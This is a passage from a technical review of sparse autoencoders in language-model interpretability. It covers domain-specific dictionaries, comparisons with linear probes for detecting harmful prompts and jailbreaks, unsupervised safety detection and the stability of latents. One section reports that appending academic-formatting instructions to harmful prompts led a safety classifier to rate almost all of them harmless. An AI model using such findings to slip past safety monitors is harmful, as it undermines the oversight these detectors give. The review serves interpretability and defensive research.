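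The firing-rate argument predicts this. The researchers also note that learning every concept in a layer might take more computing power than training the language model itself, so choosing what to cover could be the only practical option. But they describe only a few latents as evidence, and they did not report how many new ones appeared or what the dictionary lost on other subjects.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the extra latents were useful. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained one logistic regression on latents and another on raw activations, both from the model's middle layer. They did this for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had a million latents. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on one set they called "human". They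 asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

When the classifier used each latent's highest value in the prompt, latents did as well as or slightly better than raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human set, raw activations did slightly better in the Sonnet run. Oversampling the topic improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the human one. Because the extra text used to train the dictionary and the classifier's training prompts were both synthetic, some of the improvement may come from fitting generated text better rather than the topic. The human set is presumably closer to what a deployed classifier would see.

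Latents did best on a synthetic test set translated into other languages and encodings. On this set, a dictionary whose training mix was 90% topic text gave an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. This suggests that latents may transfer better than raw activations to an unfamiliar format.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifier trained on latents, so the residual held a good deal of the information about harmful prompts. They suggest that the sparsity penalty shrinks the latents' strengths, which leaves some of every latent in the residual, but they did not test this.

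### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent, meaning a user's request for something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. They expected dictionaries to do well on prompts unlike the training prompts, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a probe with thousands of weights.

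The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Some of the harmful prompts had added jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply. The training set also included harmful prompts that had been made harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless transformations that did not occur in training. The classifiers read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

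The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and held-out prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent from the existing Gemma Scope dictionary could not fit the training prompts. Classifiers using about 20 latents fitted the training prompts nearly perfectly but did distinctly worse than the probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had expected.

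DeepMind had trained that dictionary on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, much like the web-text dictionary for Qwen. The team therefore used chat data both to train new dictionaries from scratch and to fine-tune the existing one. Each approach closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. Reinitialising some latents before fine-tuning made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, even many times over. The last result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, but a few thousand repeated prompts are a much smaller change than a training mix made up mostly of topic text, and "harmful intent" is a much broader concept than one weapons category.

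The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's whole reconstruction instead of on a few latents. These probes did worse than the probe on raw activations, by the margins shown in the table.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Held-out prompts, same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

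These probes could use every latent, so the loss cannot come from limiting the classifier to a few. By this measure, training on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution shortfall. So for a category that people could label, better-chosen training text improved the dictionary, but not enough to match the probe.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It paused its own fundamental SAE research, citing other groups' negative results as well as its own because it did not consider the probing result sufficient by itself. It did not call SAEs useless, and it recommended fine-tuning a general dictionary on some chat data, which DeepMind later did for Gemma 3.

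### Why labels favour the probe

Suppose a probe has weights $\mathbf{w}$, and write $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the reconstruction error. The probe's score on an activation then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)}_{\text{available from the latents}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}}_{\text{lost}}$$

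Training a probe chooses $\mathbf{w}$ to separate the labelled examples. The dictionary's directions were fixed earlier, without using the labels, to keep the squared error low over all its training text. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for 1% of the variance, a dictionary could explain 95% of the variance and miss the difference entirely. A classifier limited to 20 latents also drops most of the terms in the sum.

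*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this split for a previously published probe. The probe's margin, roughly how clearly it separates the two classes, was 3.84 on raw activations and 1.00 on the dictionary's reconstructions, so 74% of the margin came from the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's output changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructions, but only 2.1% on raw activations.

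A linear probe isn't necessarily the best detector, though, because superposition causes interference. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Recovering these linearly takes about 20,000 dimensions, while a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs about 920. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, so in principle a good dictionary could detect things that a probe cannot.

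In their experiments with artificial data, SAEs still failed on new combinations of familiar concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues then replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. This recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true directions, but it didn't close the gap when given the directions the SAE had learned, so the problem was mainly the dictionary. On activations from Pythia-70M, the same procedure with a differently trained dictionary did beat probes on raw activations. This is the clearest sign so far that a dictionary learned without labels can beat a probe, though Pythia-70M is a very small model. For Gemma-2-2B, the reported advantage is over TopK SAEs, on all eight datasets.

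Researchers also disagree about what the DeepMind test measured. In a discussion under the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not have won. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that a close result would have satisfied him, but that the gap was large enough to imply that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts. The reconstruction results support Nanda on this, because they were not limited to a few latents.

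Marks sees more value in cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the concept. For example, it may be hard to build examples that separate a model telling people what it believes from a model telling them what they want to hear. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

### Carrying a detector to new material

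In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with a different concept, answerability (whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows). They used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, with about 131,000 latents each. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, both to pick the best latents and to train linear probes. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

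On datasets other than SQuAD, both the probe and the chosen latents gave uneven results. The chosen latents did badly on yes/no questions. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, though a few latents still did fairly well. On solvable and unsolvable equations, the probe and several latents did well at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent.

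When Heindrich and colleagues searched each of the five datasets separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy every time. The dictionary therefore had useful latents for all five, but the search on SQuAD didn't select them. This is a serious problem for a detector, because its users have to choose latents before they know what new material will look like. The study used general dictionaries, so it leaves open whether one trained on question answering would have had a single latent for answerability.

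Probes also have trouble with new data, despite the 0.999 in the DeepMind test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. A probe trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on a distilled reasoning model and a chat model derived from it, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes effectively complement text-only classifiers in detecting cyber misuse, though both had trouble when the kind of prompt changed.

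### Reading what a classifier relies on

A dictionary can also help reveal flaws in the labelled data. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier gave one latent a large weight towards "harmless", although the latent fired on instructions about academic formatting. In the synthetic data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. When they appended formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, the classifier rated almost all 900 as harmless.

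The probe on raw activations failed in the same way because it had learned the same accidental cue, but this was not visible in its weights. The researchers also looked for cues in the individual activation values with the largest probe weights, and found mostly polite thanks. Appending those phrases fooled either classifier far less often than the accidental cue did.

Smith and colleagues had a similar experience. One of their best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the dictionary had helped clean the data for the linear probe as well. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks using linear probing alone.

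The advantage may not be unique to dictionaries. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also used SAEs to find accidental cues and faulty labels, then got similar results with simple methods that used no SAE, such as looking at the ordinary text that a linear probe scores highest. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

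Interpreting a classifier through its latents takes more than listing the largest weights. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) trained linear safety classifiers on the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then presented the same requests with irrelevant context or different formatting. The change in a classifier's score is exactly the sum of each latent's weight times its change in activation, so a latent with a large weight contributes nothing to the change if its activation stays the same.

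Mei and Ma selected the latents that changed most, and in a consistent direction, across several versions of a prompt. On held-out versions, these latents contributed about twice as much to the shift in score as the latents with the largest weights. Adding the contributions to the classifier's original margin also made it easier to predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong, raising AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935 for Gemma and from 0.901 to 0.958 for Llama. These results explain the classifier's decisions but don't show that the language model itself uses the same latents.

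### Detection without harmful examples

The argument for the probe depends on having labelled examples of the harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, needed no such examples because they trained SAEs only on activations from safe material, the reverse of oversampling a dangerous topic. Their simpler method clusters the safe examples by their latents and keeps only the latents that fire most often. It then flags any input whose values on those latents are far from the nearest cluster's centre. A second method adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly.

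On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best unsupervised methods scored about 0.04 to 0.08 lower in AUROC than a probe trained with unsafe labels. The gap is wider in practice. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs, the probe caught at least 90% of unsafe ones, while the two dictionary methods caught between 26% and 72%, depending on the model. The dictionary also added little. The two methods had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909 over the five models, compared with 0.903 for a standard density model fitted directly to raw activations.

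These detectors flag unfamiliar text, which may be harmless. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources absent from training, the simpler method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models, sometimes worse than guessing. They then corrected the scores cluster by cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. This raised the two dictionary methods to between 0.962 and 0.990, against 0.953 to 0.981 for the supervised probe, and the better of the two beat the probe on every model. The density model on raw activations was less consistent after the same correction, scoring between 0.901 and 0.985 and beating the probe on one model. The harmless calibration data came from the same two sources as the harmless test data, so the result shows that a few labels can correct a known shift, but not how the detectors would handle a new one.

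## Medical text: a dictionary trained on one domain only

The Qwen researchers' dictionary trained on chat data did better on conversations and worse on web text. Someone who cares about a single subject might accept that trade-off. O'Neill and colleagues went further and trained dictionaries only on medical text. They argue that researchers should build more dictionaries of this kind and put less effort into making general ones larger.

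They argue that a dictionary has a limited number of latents, and that training on broad text fills them with generic patterns. They conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn everything it needs to represent a narrow enough domain.

### Fifty million tokens against billions

O'Neill and colleagues combined six public datasets of medical questions into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. Each example is a single string with the question, the answer options, the correct answer and sometimes an explanation. One collection of entrance-exam questions supplies 94% of the examples, while questions about research abstracts supply only 450. The text is therefore almost entirely exam questions in a fixed layout, with no patient records or conversations with patients.

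They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared them with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer. DeepMind trained those dictionaries on text like the pretraining data of the first Gemma models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*).

| | Medical dictionaries | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Design | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
| Tokens per dictionary | 49 million | 4 billion (16,000 latents), 8 billion (most widths), 16 billion (1 million latents) |
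| Latents, Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | Both widths available |
| Latents, Gemma 2 9B | Seven widths from 16,000 to 1 million | All seven available |
| Sparsity control | Penalty for missing a target L0 | Penalty for each active latent |

On medical text, the medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries at every L0. They also had higher loss recovered. Neither set underestimated the strengths of its latents by much, so shrinkage doesn't explain the gap.

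The dictionaries in this comparison have the same width, but the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 82 to 327 times as many tokens. The extra text should have helped Gemma Scope, so it is impressive that a dictionary trained on a small amount of well-chosen text did better on the chosen subject than dictionaries trained on billions of general tokens. The comparison is less useful for explaining why, because the kind of text, the amount of text and the training loss all changed together, and O'Neill and colleagues did not train a control dictionary with their own code on 49 million tokens of web text.

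The paper also describes no held-out test text. This is probably a small problem for the narrower dictionaries, which had little opportunity to memorise the collection because training made only about one pass through it. Memorisation is harder to rule out for the widest dictionary, which has one latent for every 47 training tokens.

The format of the text seems a bigger concern than memorisation. A random tenth of the collection, held out before training, would still have consisted of exam questions with the same structure, mostly from the same source. The measured advantage is therefore an advantage on the kind of text the dictionary was trained on. Each Qwen dictionary had a similar but smaller advantage on its own kind of text. Hospital notes or patient messages would better test whether the dictionary fits medicine or only medical exams.

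O'Neill and colleagues report no results outside medicine, so we don't know how much a dictionary loses by specialising. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their general dictionaries on parts of the Pile, the dictionaries did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the training text was mostly English. A medical dictionary would presumably lose much more on legal text or computer code. It might also do poorly on a medical chatbot, because a dictionary trained on exam questions has little chance to learn how a model represents users, instructions or refusals.

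### Clinical latents and word-level latents

O'Neill and colleagues then used an automated procedure to interpret the latents. They sampled 40 passages on which a latent fires, from weakly to strongly, and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write a description based on them. A language model then used the description to predict whether the latent fires on other passages. The F1 score combines the share of firing passages the model catches with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Half of the medical examples they list appear below, next to five of the nine from Gemma Scope.

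| Medical dictionary | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | "Block", "blocking" and "obstruction" | 0.94 |
| Negation or lack of association | 0.97 | Images and imaging in medical contexts | 0.91 |

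The firing-rate argument predicts this contrast, since mononucleosis is rare in general text and much more common in medical exams. But the F1 scores don't measure the contrast. The ten medical examples average 0.95, and so do the nine from Gemma Scope, because a description like "the word often" predicts firing just as well as a clinical one. The evidence that one dictionary is more clinical than the other is the list of descriptions, and O'Neill and colleagues don't explain how they chose which latents to list. They scored at most 1,000 latents per dictionary, and only those with at least 250 example passages.

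The medical list also includes latents that don't clearly correspond to a medical concept. One fires on conjunctions and prepositions that mark exceptions or inclusions. Another is called a "lapse" feature, and its two examples, a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, are related more by the word than by the condition.

In the overall F1 comparison, the medical dictionary had 65,000 latents and the Gemma Scope dictionary had 32,000. Wider dictionaries tend to have narrower latents that fire less often, as Lieberum and colleagues also found, so some of the difference in F1 could come from width. Gemma Scope includes a 65,000-latent dictionary for the same layer, so a matched comparison was possible. A better test of coverage would be to choose a list of diseases, drugs and anatomical terms in advance and search both dictionaries for each one, as Templeton and colleagues did with chemical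 elements and cities.

The discussion section also states that steering evaluations confirmed more precise control over the model's medical behaviour, but the paper contains no steering method or results. The abstract mentions human evaluations of the latents, but the methods section describes only the automated procedure. The support for the medical latents therefore comes from reconstruction, descriptions and an analysis of the remaining error.

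### What the reconstruction error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) introduced this analysis for general dictionaries. It measures how much of the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ a linear regression can predict from the activation $\mathbf{x}$. If the regression predicts the error well, the missing part was present in the activation in a simple, linear form that a better dictionary might have learned.

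The first regression predicts only the size of the error, $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. To see why this is informative, suppose the error consists of concepts for which the dictionary has no latent. Say that their directions $\mathbf{u}_j$ are almost perpendicular and that their strengths on a given token are $s_j$. Then

$$\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 \approx \sum_j s_j^2 \approx \sum_j c_j\, s_j \approx \Big(\sum_j c_j \mathbf{u}_j\Big)\cdot \mathbf{x}$$

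The second step assumes, for simplicity, that each concept has about the same strength $c_j$ whenever it is present. The third calculates each strength from the activation's component along that concept's direction. The result is a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$, so the size of an error made up of missing concepts should be predictable. Engels and colleagues could predict between 70% and 95% of the variation in error size for dictionaries on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

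The second regression predicts the whole error vector $\mathbf{e}$, using a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ chosen to make $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$ as close to $\mathbf{e}$ as possible. If the dictionary consistently lacks a direction, the error contains that direction multiplied by its strength, which a matrix can compute from the activation. This regression worked less well than the first, capturing between 15% and 72% of the variation, and less for wider dictionaries. Engels and colleagues also checked that the matrix was not merely correcting shrinkage, which would have made the predicted error point the same way as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

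The last step adds the predicted error back to the reconstruction and measures what is still missing:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x})$$

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, including layer 20 of the 9B model, widening the dictionary while keeping the number of active latents per token (L0) similar shrank only the linear part of the error, which can be predicted linearly from the activations. The nonlinear part stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues inferred that the linear part must contain concepts that narrower dictionaries had not yet learned, and that the new latents in wider dictionaries came from it.

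They tested this by training new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of that part's variance unexplained, while the SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. The latents of the linear part's SAE were also about five percentage points easier to describe. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

O'Neill and colleagues ran the same analysis on medical text for Gemma 2 9B. Both the size of the medical dictionaries' error and the error vector itself were less predictable than Gemma Scope's, and more of the error was nonlinear. They concluded that Gemma Scope's error still contained medical concepts a dictionary could have learned, and that the medical dictionaries had learned most of them. The invented numbers below illustrate this pattern.

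| Share of the total variance (invented numbers) | Gemma Scope | Medical dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the dictionary | 70% | 87% |
| Error that the matrix predicts | 18% | 3% |
| Nonlinear remainder | 12% | 10% |

The total error falls from 30% to 13%, while the nonlinear share of that error rises from 40% to about 77%.

### Has the dictionary captured medicine?

The reported results do not quite fit that pattern. O'Neill and colleagues define the nonlinear FVU as a share of the total variance, as Engels and colleagues did, and report that it was higher for the medical dictionaries. Yet they also describe the remaining nonlinear error as smaller. In the invented table, that error falls from 12% to 10%, so the nonlinear FVU would be lower. If the nonlinear FVU rose, the medical dictionaries left more nonlinear error than Gemma Scope did, even though their total error was smaller.

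A rise in unpredictable error could mean that the dictionary is less finished rather than more complete. A latent that switches on and off unreliably produces an error that no fixed matrix can predict, and a dictionary trained on relatively few tokens might have more latents like that. Engels and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for Gemma Scope. They replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each activation, which reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues didn't report the same check on the medical dictionaries.

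The regressions also average over tokens, as the training loss does. A rare disease affects only a handful of tokens, so a dictionary can miss it completely without making the error noticeably more predictable. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear about five times in the whole medical corpus. The analysis could show that the dictionary has captured most of the common linear structure in exam questions, but it provides little evidence about rare concepts, which were a main reason for training on a single domain.

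The remaining error also matters, even though it is nonlinear. Engels and colleagues put each part of the error back into the model separately, and each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

Engels and colleagues fitted their regressions on 150,000 activations and scored them on 97,000 others. O'Neill and colleagues don't describe such a split. Scoring on the fitting data would make the errors of both sets of dictionaries look more predictable, so it probably wouldn't reverse the comparison.

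### Would a second run find the same latents?

A dictionary can reconstruct medical text well and still contain latents that depend on its random starting weights. O'Neill and colleagues list this dependence among the weaknesses of training on broad text, citing *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). But Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and found the dependence in three language models, so it's not clear that training on narrower text would remove it. O'Neill and colleagues matched their latents with those of Gemma Scope, but they don't report training a second medical dictionary with different starting weights.

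Paulo and Belrose paired latents one to one, much as Cho and colleagues did, but separately for encoder weights and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M activations from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

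Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.865, although its nearest match in the other dictionary responded to something else. A medical latent with a convincing description may therefore still not appear in a second run.

Their results are mixed for the medical case. Wider dictionaries shared fewer latents and longer training increased the overlap, so dictionaries with a million latents trained on 49 million tokens would overlap poorly. However, the latents that fired most often tended to be shared by every dictionary, and training on medical text makes latents for medical concepts fire more often. They did not test the JumpReLU design, but designs that penalised the sum of activation strengths were more repeatable than TopK.

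*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) comes closest to the medical study's token count. It compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was close to the reference at 5 million and very close at 25 to 50 million. The share of matching latents, by the same criterion that Paulo and Belrose used, grew much more slowly. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B with two designs, including BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each token.

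| Training activations | Shared with the reference, ReLU | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

In one example, the 5-million dictionary had a latent for medical words, particularly about cancer and disease, but its best match in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and code. The two latents' cosine similarity was only moderate.

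By this measure, 50 million tokens are enough for good reconstruction but leave most latents different from those of a longer run. The result doesn't transfer directly to the medical dictionaries, because these experiments used broad web text. A narrow collection has less variety to learn, so the same number of tokens may train a dictionary more fully. The study also doesn't show how many latents two separate 500-million-token runs would share, and that number might not be much higher than 29% for BatchTopK. The measured agreement could overstate the overlap between separate runs, because in two of the three example pairs the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be an unlikely coincidence unless the runs shared their starting weights.

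Description scores were no better as a guide to how much data a dictionary needs. They did not rise consistently with more data, and some smaller dictionaries scored higher than the reference. Replacing random sampling with a method that picks activations far apart from each other usually improved descriptions but worsened reconstruction. So even though the medical latents have high F1 scores and reconstruct well, training the dictionary again could produce a quite different one.

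### What stays the same between runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 with different starting weights and measured how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the test was more lenient and the dictionaries were smaller. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

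The unstable latents contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their lower firing rates, and explained variance still fell far less than when they removed the stable ones. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface features of text. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents. In the medical list, "lapse" looks like the unstable type and a latent for a disease looks more like the stable type, but this is only a guess from the descriptions.

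Together, the unstable latents still spanned a similar region of activation space in every run, with fewer effective dimensions than the region spanned by the stable latents. The individual directions differed between runs. A second training run of a medical dictionary might therefore cover the same region but split it into different concepts. That would be fine for reconstructing activations, but it would not support a claim that the model has one particular medical concept.

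Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a normal dictionary. This would take little compute for medical text, since ten runs on 49 million tokens would use 490 million in total, about an eighth of what DeepMind used for its narrowest Gemma Scope dictionary. However, a latent that recurs in every run might not represent medicine, because a latent for a quirk of the exam layout would recur too.

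*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder throughout training with a search like that of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Across four vision and language settings, this made the directions 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE designs, and the latents' strengths 35.9% more consistent. On artificial data with known directions, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also recovered more of the true directions (correlation 0.90). Standard SAEs did worse on both consistency and recovery as the number of directions grew and as some became much more common than others.

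## Rare concepts: adapting an existing dictionary to a new domain

O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical dictionaries from random weights, so some latents went to patterns that medical text shares with ordinary prose, such as commas and verbs. A trained general dictionary already has latents for these patterns. The Qwen researchers had hoped to train one general dictionary and reuse it for every task, but in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, their report on the chat-data experiment, they wrote that this now seemed much less likely. They suggested either training extremely wide dictionaries on diverse text or finding efficient ways to adapt an existing dictionary to a new domain. Adaptation is more practical for rare concepts, because a general dictionary has to be wider to cover rarer concepts.

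### Three ways to use a few million tokens

Drori (2024), in *Domain specific SAEs*, compared three ways of getting latents for a subject from a small amount of text. He used textbooks on single subjects, such as high-school biology or college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. His general dictionary, trained on web text, had 16 latents for every dimension of the activations in layer 12 of Gemma 2B. From there he took three routes:

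- The fine-tuned dictionary is the general dictionary after further training on the textbooks.
- The direct dictionary ignores the general one. It is small, with 2 latents per dimension, and learns from the textbooks alone.
- The residual dictionary is equally small and learns to predict what the general dictionary gets wrong on the textbooks, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The general dictionary stays frozen, and the two outputs are added together.

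The general dictionary added prediction error on the textbooks, and Drori first measured how much of it each method removed. The fine-tuned and direct dictionaries removed slightly more than the residual one, even though the residual dictionary and its frozen partner together had slightly more latents than the fine-tuned one.

The other comparisons favoured the residual dictionary. Its latents typically fired much less often on web text, and their directions were less similar to those of the general latents. Drori and a colleague, Wilson Wu, also rated 100 random latents from each dictionary on how specific they were to college mathematics, without knowing which dictionary each came from. The residual latents scored higher on average, and the result for biology was similar. Of the 200 latents from each method, the raters marked 22 residual and 7 direct ones as particularly "nice", a count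 that Drori says was mostly for fun and based on taste.

The raters left out the fine-tuned dictionary because its latents had the same strongest examples as the general ones, and therefore the same descriptions. The encoder weights had hardly changed, and fine-tuning had improved reconstruction through many small adjustments rather than new concepts. Drori tested only one model and a few subjects and calls all his conclusions tentative, but the result raises the question of whether other methods that fine-tune a general dictionary also improve reconstruction on a domain without producing new latents.

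### Retrieving text from a few examples

Most people interested in a rare subject don't have a million tokens of text about it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start from a small seed set, use it to search a large web collection for similar text, and fine-tune a general dictionary on the text they find. They call the fine-tuned dictionary a specialized SAE. Drori uses the same name for his residual dictionary, so the two are easy to confuse.

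In the physics experiment, the seed was 9,200 tokens from physics papers, and Muhamed and colleagues compared several ways of searching the web collection. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed and gives more weight to uncommon words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed's. A third method, TracIn, estimates directly whether training on a candidate text $z$ would help with the seed $z'$:

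$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss on a text changes with the dictionary's weights. If the gradients for the candidate and the seed point the same way, their dot product is positive, and a small training step on the candidate should also lower the loss on the seed. Muhamed and colleagues used BM25 or dense retrieval to narrow the collection to 1%, then ranked the remaining texts by TracIn.

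Each method selected 13.9 million tokens for fine-tuning a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2B. For comparison, the same dictionary was fine-tuned on the whole web collection. The fine-tuned dictionaries were tested on more physics papers and on physics instructions, which have a different format. On the papers, TracIn gave the lowest prediction error at a given L0, narrowly ahead of dense retrieval, followed by BM25 and then training on the whole collection. An experiment on toxic text, starting from only 4,072 tokens, gave much the same order.

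BM25 did much worse on the instructions than on the papers. Training repeatedly on the seed text improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions, which suggests that the dictionary was learning the format of physics papers as well as the physics. The medical dictionaries may similarly have learned the format of exam questions.

### Did fine-tuning add concepts?

To see whether the specialized dictionary covered rarer concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent's direction most strongly promotes in the model's output, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The dictionary fine-tuned on text selected by dense retrieval covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the one fine-tuned on the whole web collection, and many of them were physics terms.

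This study and Drori measured different parts of the latent, which may be why their results seem to conflict. The token lists depend only on the latent's direction, which the decoder sets, while the encoder determines when the latent fires. Drori found that fine-tuning changed the encoder least. A small change in direction could put a physics term on a latent's list without changing the text that activates it.

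The latent descriptions in the appendix of *Decoding Dark Matter* suggest that fine-tuning mostly preserved the existing latents but changed some. Of the first ten latents, six were active on physics papers in the general dictionary. After fine-tuning, four of these had nearly the same description: the digit 0 in citations, mathematical notation, commas and abbreviated references. One changed from punctuation to the word "by" before a variable, and another from noun phrases to digits. A seventh latent became active and seemed to respond to academic writing about science. Ten latents are too few to support a general claim, and a language model's descriptions vary somewhat anyway.

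### Tilting the loss towards the worst cases

Retrieving text on one subject raises the firing rates of all its concepts, but some remain much rarer than others. The ordinary loss is an average, so it still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore replaced it with a tilted loss, which depends mostly on the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst. For a batch of $N$ tokens with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it is

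$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

The tilt $t$ sets how strongly the worst examples dominate. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. For example, four tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have an average loss of 3. With $t = 1$, the exponentials are about 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 and 8,103, their mean is about 2,028, and its logarithm is about 7.6.

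Training responds to the slope of the loss, so each token's influence on the weights is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. The example shows how quickly that influence shifts:

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Influence of the token with loss 9 |
|---|---|---|
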